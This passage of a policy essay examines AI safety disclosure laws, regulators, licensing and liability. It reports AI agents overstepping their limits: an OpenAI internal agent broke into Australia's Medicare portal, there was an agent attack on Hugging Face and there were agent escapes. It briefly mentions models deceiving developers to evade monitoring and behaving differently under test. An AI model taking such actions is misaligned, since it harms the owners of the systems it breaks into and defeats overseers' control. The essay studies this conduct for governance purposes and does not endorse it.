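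The inventory seems to have worked mostly because of two features. Companies all had to report the same quantity on the same form, so a journalist could rank them in an afternoon, and a bad ranking cost them money. AI safety frameworks have neither feature. Each company writes its own framework, chooses its own thresholds and describes its safeguards in its own words.

Counting incidents would come closer, but the counts could mislead. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state's complaint says that OpenAI told officials it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported these cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A rival that never searched its records could truthfully report none. A fair ranking would have to show how thoroughly each company had searched, or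 it would penalize the careful ones.

Companies may also gain from openness. In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue that developers who document their safety decisions reduce their exposure to lawsuits. They cite research on the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers valued good records. They also warn that paperwork can hide problems. Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan's nuclear industry followed its formal procedures while disregarding uncomfortable knowledge, a practice researchers called "strategic overlooking".

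### What developers must publish now

Lawmakers have started to require some disclosure from AI developers, partly because lawmakers themselves know so little. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*: governments may entrench bad rules if they act early, but leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, presents California's SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma, because it makes companies produce the evidence that later laws will need. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed the law with an argument that was more persuasive before the summer of 2026. It objected that the law made companies prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

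California, New York and the European Union now have the most detailed rules. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | What the public sees | What the authorities receive | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The safety framework, and a report on each new model that summarises its risk assessments | Critical safety incidents, and regular summaries of the risks of models used in-house | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
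| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same as in California | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where the public needs them to assess or reduce the risk | Full frameworks and model reports, and serious incidents | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

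In California the public learns far less about incidents than about companies' safety plans. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, will publish a yearly summary that leaves out names. The California Legislature exempted the reports themselves from the state's public records law because they might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Those risks are a good reason to withhold technical details for a time, but a poor reason never to name the company that had the accident.

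The law also defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. Harm to property counts only above the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless it happens during a test designed to provoke it. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state held that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold.

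OpenAI has since asked for a broader law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls". This would be an improvement, and it is a change for a company that opposed California's earlier safety bill in 2024. But a duty to monitor would not by itself require developers to tell the third party. The Australian government had reason to care about that difference.

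### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an internal agent a question about medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute. Then, early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data.

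Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament:

- **By 12 August.** OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, which it found while reviewing billions of past agent runs. That was at most 54 days after the breach, and the team may have noticed it sooner.
- **10 September.** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at least 29 days after making that record. It wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public.
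- **11 September.** Staff found the email about a day and a half later, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.
- **19 September.** The Prime Minister's office and the country's cybersecurity coordinator heard about the breach, nine days after the email.
- **24 September.** The public found out, 97 days after the breach.

OpenAI deserves some credit. It searched for old incidents, told the agency how the agent had got in, and offered supporting evidence. It found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, and security researchers normally tell the owner of a faulty system privately before going public. That custom explains why OpenAI didn't publish in August, but not why the agency had to wait at least 29 days while the portal still had a flaw that anyone else might have found.

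Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government was also responsible for some of the later delay. Officials needed time to confirm and fix the flaw, but the messages show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

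None of the three sets of rules clearly applied to the breach. New York's law was not yet in force. The breach injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so it fell well below California's threshold. The EU regulates models sold in Europe, and this was an unreleased model that broke into a computer in Australia. If the rules had applied and the reporting period had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 15 August under New York's rules, 17 August under the EU's and 27 August under California's.

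Even a report that met every deadline would have gone to officials in Sacramento, New York or Brussels, and none of the rules requires a developer to tell the victim. Ordinary data protection laws wouldn't have helped, because they usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, and Services Australia couldn't report something it hadn't noticed. Nozick, Hansson and Scanlon would probably agree that the person whose system the agent entered has the first claim to know.

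OpenAI and California disagree about how open the company has been since the Hugging Face hack. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California says in its lawsuit that the true extent of the risk is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports. Its report on the Hugging Face attack is unusually detailed, but the public can't tell from an account of one attack how common smaller breaches are, or whether other developers have had more.

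### Who should be told what

How much to disclose depends on the kind of information and what the recipient can do with it. Suppose an unreleased model learns during testing to break into a common type of hospital software, and in one test it gets into a real hospital's systems. The developer should tell the hospital and the software's maker at once, before anyone in the table, because they can stop the harm.

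| | Everyone | Regulators | Evaluators | No one outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That the danger exists | That the model can break into hospital systems, and why the company is still developing it | The same, sooner, with an estimate of how likely and how serious an attack would be | The same, in time to test the claim | Nothing |
| Test results | How often the model succeeded, how that compares with the company's threshold, and who ran the tests | Full results, including those for unreleased models | Complete records, so that they can reclassify doubtful cases | Nothing, once the company has removed the working attacks |
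| The incident | What happened, and when the company found out and told the hospital, after the flaw is fixed | A first report within days, before the fix | Logs of what the model did | Any patients' records that the model copied, which the company should delete |
| Technical detail | A general description of the safeguards | Enough about the flaw to warn other hospitals | Supervised access to the model | The model's weights and the working attack code |

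Evaluators need more detail than the public does, and enough independence for the public to believe them. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two California laws that create a framework for outside audits of AI systems and a state register of auditors with rules on independence. Until such audits are routine, the public relies on each company's own choice of what to withhold. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

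The riskiest cell in the table lets a company wait until it has fixed a flaw before it tells everyone about an incident, because a company in no hurry could wait for years. Security researchers have a workable answer, which is to set a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days and then publishes, even if the flaw remains unfixed. A similar limit for AI incidents would protect other hospitals while the developer worked on a repair. After 90 days, a developer that wanted more time would have to persuade a regulator, as the physicists of 1940 had to leave the decision to a committee.

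## Should the public decide, and can regulators do it on the public's behalf?

A right to be told gives people information and reasons, but they can refuse only if they have a right to decide. For example, a developer that warned every hospital about its model's hacking skills would have met its duty to inform them, but the hospitals would still have no way to make it stop work on the model.

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks forms of public participation by how much power they give citizens. Arnstein, who had advised the American government on participation in housing programmes, described eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Informing people is the third rung and consulting them is the fourth. She called both tokenism when nothing obliges officials to act on what they hear. The disclosure laws for AI reach the third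 rung because they inform the public.

### The case for a public decision

How much danger is acceptable is partly a question of values, so skill at building models isn't enough to answer it. When a company releases a model, it chooses a level of risk for everyone and keeps an unusually large share of the gain. Elected lawmakers at least answer to many of the people who bear the risk.

Some political philosophers think that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) concludes that this principle would give almost everybody in the world a vote on almost everything. That seems absurd for a town's parking rules but less so for frontier AI. Australians whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent entered, for example, can't vote for California's legislature or for Congress. The principle therefore supports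 international decisions about frontier AI better than national ones, but no international body has the power to make them.

### The case against

Voters know little about most policies, and the economist Anthony Downs explained why this is reasonable in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). One vote almost never changes an election result, so a voter who spends a weekend studying AI safety gains almost nothing from it.

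A public vote can also be a crude tool. In November 2026, American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But a measure against a data centre mostly affects where a company builds and who pays for the electricity. The company can build elsewhere without changing how it tests its models. The results show that people want a say, but not which risks from AI most of them would accept.

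Public decisions are also slow, and rival countries may not wait for them. If American voters stopped the training of frontier models for a year, developers abroad could carry on. This is a serious objection to any national pause, but it isn't a reason to leave the decision to companies. A company that pauses alone faces the same problem with fewer remedies, since only governments can sign treaties or control chip exports.

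### What happened when organisers asked

Citizens' juries, assemblies and deliberative polls try to solve Downs's problem. Organisers choose people at random, so that the group roughly resembles the population, and give them balanced information and time to question experts. Each person's opinion now counts for something, so it is worth thinking about. Several organisers have tried this, or something close to it, with AI:

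| Organiser | Who took part | What they concluded | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, 2019 | Two juries of 18 people, for five days each | Accuracy matters more than explanations in medicine, but explanations matter at least as much in hiring and criminal justice | The organisers drew on the findings in official guidance |
| Meta and Stanford University, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Chatbots may behave like humans if users know what they are talking to | Meta published the results but was free to ignore them |
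| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans, online | Principles for a chatbot, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own | Anthropic trained an experimental model on them, and later gave Claude one of them, on disability rights |
| Connected by Data, a British campaign group, 2023 | 11 people, in the week of the first international AI safety summit | The world needs a governing body for AI that includes citizens | No government had to reply |

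The 2019 juries are good evidence that ordinary people know enough to help. They wanted explanations for some decisions but not all. Someone having a stroke needs the right diagnosis quickly, whereas a rejected job applicant needs reasons to challenge the rejection.

But the organisers chose the questions. Meta and Anthropic asked mainly how a chatbot should behave, and none of the four groups had any power over whether a company trained or released a more capable model.

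Ireland gave its citizens more influence in 2016, when it asked an assembly of 99 randomly chosen people to consider the country's constitutional restrictions on abortion. Parliament had committed the government in advance to answer each recommendation. The assembly recommended a change, parliament called a referendum, and 66% of voters approved the change in May 2018, eighteen months after the assembly's first discussions. A developer may release several models in that time, so an assembly could not approve each one.

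### Setting the limit once

The public could instead set a limit on risk and leave someone else to apply it. Britain came close to doing this for nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, a lawyer, spent 340 days hearing evidence on a proposed reactor at Sizewell, in Suffolk. His 1987 report asked the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, to publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, so that people could debate them.

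The regulator published its figures in 1988 and invited comments. It proposed that nobody living near a plant should face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of dying because of it. In 2001 it added that any single accident at an industrial site that could kill 50 or more people should have less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year. California's SB 53 uses a similar number of victims to define a catastrophe, but sets no limit on how likely one can be.

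No AI regulator has published such a limit, and Amodei's estimates suggest why developers might not welcome one. His lowest estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity is 10%, or about 1 in 500 a year if spread evenly over fifty years. That is ten times the British limit for an accident that kills 50 people. Nobody could refuse a particular model on the basis of such a guess, but it does show how much looser the standard for AI is, and no electorate has approved that standard.

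### What regulators are for

Most people will never sit on an assembly, so they usually act through lawmakers, who write rules, and regulators, who apply them. Regulators can do some things that assemblies, investors and employees can't.

Regulators can bind every competitor at once, so no company loses customers to a law-abiding rival by obeying. In the earlier game between two developers, an agreement to wait needed a penalty of more than 35 for breaking it. A regulator can impose that penalty on both, though if it catches only half of the offenders, the penalty must exceed 70. The European Union did this with its ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies can't sell such a system anywhere in the EU, and they risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU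 bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

A regulator can also compel a company to hand over information, whereas an outside evaluator needs the company's consent. If the law allows, it can stop a release too. Both powers depend on knowing what to ask for, and the people who know that best usually work for the companies.

### The 737 MAX

American aviation is the main test of letting companies check their own work for a regulator. An airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the agency delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act for the FAA while the manufacturer pays them. In 2019 the agency's acting head told senators that the FAA would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The manufacturer's engineers also know the aircraft best. The results looked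 excellent. For almost sixteen years after February 2009, no accident on a large American passenger airline killed more than one person.

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. False readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

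The FAA at first delegated to Boeing 28 of the company's 87 plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules. By November 2016, Boeing was handling 79 of 91 plans. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work. In a company survey that year, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

The FAA also lacked important information. Boeing first designed MCAS to work only at high speed, but in 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but the engineers responsible for certification and the officials who set pilot training did not. Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the training officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. Boeing had also found in a simulator that a pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond to the software could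 lose the aircraft, and it didn't tell the FAA.

Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle with the Justice Department. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him.

The FAA also made a serious mistake. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the FAA did so two days later, after most of the world. A regulator that has approved a product finds it hard to admit that it was wrong, so it helps to have a second regulator that never approved it.

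In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. It also limited the FAA's ability to delegate approval of critical new features to manufacturers before examining the assumptions behind them, and gave the agency a say over which of the manufacturers' employees may act for it. Even so, a panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, and the head of the FAA told senators that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too much on paperwork audits.

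AI regulators depend on companies even more. Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) reports that Europe's team overseeing the riskiest models is small, and that even fewer independent evaluators are able to test them. It cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Outside evaluators rely on the companies as well. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI, and a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An evaluator shouldn't need donated credits from the company it is investigating, though this doesn't show that METR softened its findings.

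The American nuclear regulator avoids this by recovering most of its budget through fees on the companies it oversees. Those companies don't choose its inspectors. An AI regulator could work the same way, by picking the evaluator and billing the developer.

### Making the developer prove it

The FAA could at least refuse a certificate. Nuclear regulators have similar power, because a company must satisfy them that a reactor is safe before running it. American regulators had much weaker control over medicines until 1962, because a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a fixed period. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept objecting to an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, because she found the safety evidence inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but few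 in the United States.

In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so that a company must prove its drug safe and effective and wait for approval. Frontier AI is less restricted in America than drugs were before that change, since a developer doesn't have to give any agency a chance to object.

Thalidomide harmed some American children anyway, because the manufacturer had given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors to try on patients. The FDA therefore introduced rules for trials as well. A company must now submit its plan and wait 30 days before it tests a new drug on people, and the agency can halt the trial. These trial rules are a more useful model for AI than the approval rules. A licence for release would not have applied to the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, but a duty to file a plan for dangerous tests might have.

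Licensing can delay or block useful products. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the new law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year, and patients can die while they wait for a good one. His critics replied that many of the missing drugs would not have worked. Licensing also needs a test that a bad product will fail. Drug companies can compare patients who take a drug with those who don't, but no comparable trial exists for loss of control, since a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Without such a trial, a licensing agency could end up checking only paperwork. It would do better to begin with dangers that evaluators can already measure, such as a model's skill at breaking into computer systems.

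### What regulators can do now

Only China, of the jurisdictions below, makes companies wait for officials before releasing a model to the public, and only for some services:

| | Approval before release | What officials can demand | Power to stop a release | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No | Documents, and access to the model and its source code | Yes, for the EU market | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
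| Illinois, from 2027 | No | Incident reports, and a yearly outside audit from 2028 | No express power | $3 million |
| California | No | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | No express power | $1 million |
| United States, federal | No | Nothing under a general AI safety law | No general power | None specific to frontier AI |
| China | Yes, for many public services | A security assessment and registration | Yes | Depends on the law the company breaks |

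The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. The Commission can also make a developer's own promises binding, which would make it harder for companies to drop a pledge, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

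The fine is smaller than it sounds because the Commission bases the limit on the previous year's turnover. OpenAI's limit in 2026 is about $390 million. Anthropic's limit in 2027 will be at least $1 billion, which is about eight days of its revenue at the 2026 rate. The power to take a model off the market is much more likely than a fine to change a company's decision.

The Commission calls discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). But it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents.

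The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers a model that a company is still testing, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes as an open question. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an official told journalists that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Some lawyers disagree with this reading, and the companies may challenge it in court. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

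Illinois passed the first American law that requires audits of frontier developers. From 2028, any frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an outside auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor and can restrict how it copies or removes documents. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has published the required plan and followed it, so a developer with a weak plan could pass.

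The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, because the state doesn't judge whether a model is good or bad. The largest fine is $3 million, which Anthropic takes in as revenue in a little over half an hour.

In September 2026 California approved its register of auditors and SB 813, which requires a state agency to set standards for independent verifiers by 2028. Developers don't have to hire a verifier, according to the statute in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A developer that does can cite the audit in court, where it counts as evidence but doesn't settle the case. This gives careful companies a reason to volunteer but doesn't stop careless ones from opting out. The law's author said California had acted because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial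 Intelligence Safety Risks*.

For a year, the federal government has done more to restrain state regulators than to regulate AI. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed that federal policy overrides laws like Colorado's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, replied that neither the president nor the agency has that authority. Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one.

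The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from a Republican and a Democrat. Its first version would have barred states from placing new duties on developers over transparency, audits and incident reports. In November its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, for example, a state could still require reports within 24 hours, but the federal deadline would override California's 15-day one.

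Technology companies want one national standard because different state rules are expensive to follow, especially for small firms. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year block on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The 737 MAX case partly supports him, since other regulators acted first when the FAA hesitated. But each state would need its own experts, and good ones are scarce.

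Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. A business group has since called for power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump could veto a law granting that power. With 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override him.

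**China.** Under rules from 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register the service. These rules weaken the claim that any American delay would hand the lead to unregulated Chinese rivals. But the assessment mostly covers content, including whether answers respect "core socialist values", and the rules don't cover research models that the public can't use. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) presents the rules as a way to reduce risk, but a Chinese team wrote it. China has the strongest approval requirement of the five, but its public has the least control over it, because voters can't replace the government that decides what passes.

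Most countries are further behind. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the same organisation assessed 24 countries and found that most had institutions for governing AI but were weaker at testing models and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

### Who writes the rules?

A regulator with strong powers can still serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, which is called regulatory capture. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that an industry can also profit by weakening rules. Boeing lobbied for a law that let manufacturers do more of their own safety certification, and the president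 signed it weeks before the Lion Air crash.

Critics also accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of regulatory capture. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk distracts from existing dangers such as military use (ABC News). Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to that company's training pause.

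The charge that these companies want rules to shut out small rivals is weak for now. The Illinois audits apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act applies only to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power, so a start-up could ignore both. The evidence is better for the other kind of capture, because the state laws hold companies mainly to safety plans they write themselves, and the trade body for large technology firms has fought stricter state laws.

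Companies' support for regulation can also change quickly. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked senators for an agency to license the most capable models. Two years later he told them that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By September 2026 he and Amodei were calling for independent tests before release. He may have had good reasons each time, but lawmakers who wait for the industry's consent could wait a long time or get a rule that suits the industry at the time.

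Regulators need the companies' engineers, as the FAA needed Boeing's. SB 813 guarantees safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies a place in the working groups that help set California's standards. Competitors may at least correct one another. The agency must consult consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate", and the law doesn't mention ordinary residents. In Cambridge in 1976, by contrast, scientists gave evidence and a board of residents made the recommendation.

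## Who pays for harm, and can a court stop unsafe development?

Regulators can tell a company to be careful before anything goes wrong. Courts mostly act afterwards, when they decide who must pay, but the prospect of paying can influence a company years earlier. A restaurant owner who knows customers could sue over food poisoning has a good reason to fix the fridge before anyone gets sick. Liability therefore helps determine who works to prevent harm, as well as who pays for it.

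### Who could have prevented it most cheaply?

Courts decide most accident cases under the rule of negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about whether a barge's owner should have kept someone on board, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that owners are negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the possible loss multiplied by its probability. Under strict liability, the other main rule, people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. American courts apply it to activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully, such as blasting with explosives.

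The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that strict liability can discourage careful people from risky activities in a way that negligence does not. A careful blaster pays nothing for accidents under negligence, so she has no financial reason to blast less often. Under strict liability she pays even for accidents that care couldn't prevent, so she has to consider whether each blast is worth the risk. Much the same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to run a dangerous test.

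Often several parties could have prevented an accident. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American law professor Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost should fall on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. He wanted to reduce the combined cost of accidents and precautions, so he cared less about who was at fault. If nobody could tell who could have avoided the accident most cheaply, he would put the cost on the party best placed to pay someone else to prevent it.

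Suppose a clinic installs a chatbot to answer questions about medicines, and its staff load the adult dose table for child patients. The figures here are invented. One clinic in 100 makes this mistake, and each mistake does $100,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $1,000 per clinic. A clinic could check its installation for $200, while the developer would have to spend $600 to send someone. Parents can't check, because they never see the table. The clinic should therefore pay for the harm, and if it expects to pay, it will do the check.

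But the developer could perhaps also make the chatbot refuse questions about doses until someone at the clinic confirms the patients' ages. If that feature costs $50,000 to build and 10,000 clinics use the chatbot, it costs $5 per clinic, and the developer becomes the cheapest avoider. A court that always blamed the clinic would give the developer little reason to build it. In theory the clinics could share the cost, but small customers usually accept a developer's standard terms.

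The attack on Hugging Face is simpler because it involved no clinic and no user. OpenAI could have prevented the harm far more easily, by cutting its test off from outside networks, whereas Hugging Face would have had to defend itself against every possible attacker without knowing that a test was under way. Under negligence, lawyers would still argue about whether reasonable staff would have stopped the run on 27 June, and OpenAI could point out that its agents later escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. Under strict liability neither point would matter. American courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could defeat a claim by the victim of a cyberattack.

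Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that nobody can make a model safe in isolation, because the harm depends on how people use it. The same persuasive email can serve a marketing campaign or a scam, and the model usually lacks the information to distinguish them. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, for example in filters that catch malicious links. This is a good reason not to blame developers for everything their customers do, but it doesn't excuse OpenAI, because in July the company controlled the setting as well as the model.

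### When the company can't pay

Liability encourages care only if the responsible party can pay the damages. A company that can't is called judgment-proof, and Shavell analysed its incentives in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If a firm with $100 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion a year. The firm can't pay more than it has, so its expected payment is at most $100 million a year, or 1% of the expected harm. In the earlier game between two developers, waiting was worthwhile only if a company bore more than 80% of the harm.

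Now suppose a precaution would halve the risk and so prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year. Whether the firm takes it depends on the cost and the rule:

| Yearly cost of the precaution | Worth it for society? | Does the firm take it under strict liability? | Does it take it under negligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $80 million | Yes | No | Yes |
| $1 billion | Yes | No | No |

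Under strict liability, the precaution halves the firm's expected payment, saving it $50 million. Under negligence, it saves $100 million, because a firm that took reasonable care owes nothing. Negligence therefore gives the firm more reason to take the precaution, provided a court would recognise that skipping it was careless. Neither rule gives the firm a financial reason to spend $1 billion to prevent $5 billion of harm. Shavell added that such firms take part in too many dangerous activities and have too little reason to buy insurance.

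An AI company's high share price doesn't solve the problem, because much of it reflects future profits that investors would stop expecting on the day of the disaster.

### Making companies feel the whole risk

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants courts to make AI developers pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes punitive damages, a payment on top of compensation, when a developer causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. These payments should add up to the expected cost of disasters too large for the company to pay for afterwards.

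In the example, that leaves $9.9 billion a year to collect. If the firm has two near misses a year, a court could charge it $4.95 billion for each, which it can afford. If it has one every twenty years, the court would have to charge $198 billion, about twice what the firm owns. The proposal therefore works only if near misses happen at least about once a decade.

Weil's proposal would require substantial changes to American law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If the July attack had cost Hugging Face $10 million, a court could seldom have added more than about $90 million in punitive damages. Courts also normally require malice or recklessness before awarding such damages, a condition Weil would drop. Juries would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened.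 Companies might also stop looking for their own near misses. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records, and it would have had less reason to search if each discovery could cost it billions.

Lawmakers could instead make developers buy insurance, as most countries do with drivers. If the firm in the example had to insure itself for $1 trillion, the expected payout would rise from $0.1 billion to $1 billion a year, and the insurer would charge at least that much. A safer firm could then get a lower premium. But if insurers can't tell careful developers from careless ones, both pay the same, and insurance weakens their incentive to be careful. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers do much less to prevent harm than advocates of insurance claim.

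Insurers would also have to be willing to sell the cover, and many are starting to exclude AI instead. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability policies. These can exclude injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation, or only some of these. W.R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. A clinic whose general policy contains such a clause would have to rely on its malpractice cover, if that still includes AI. Some specialists do sell AI cover. Armilla, a Canadian company, offers policies backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London for losses that occur when an AI system performs worse than expected, but these suit a faulty chatbot much better than a $10 trillion disaster.

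Congress faced a similar insurance shortage in 1957, when private insurers would cover only $60 million for a nuclear accident. The Price-Anderson Act provided up to $500 million more in government money and capped operators' liability. Operators must now buy $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Together these sources provide about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any costs beyond that.

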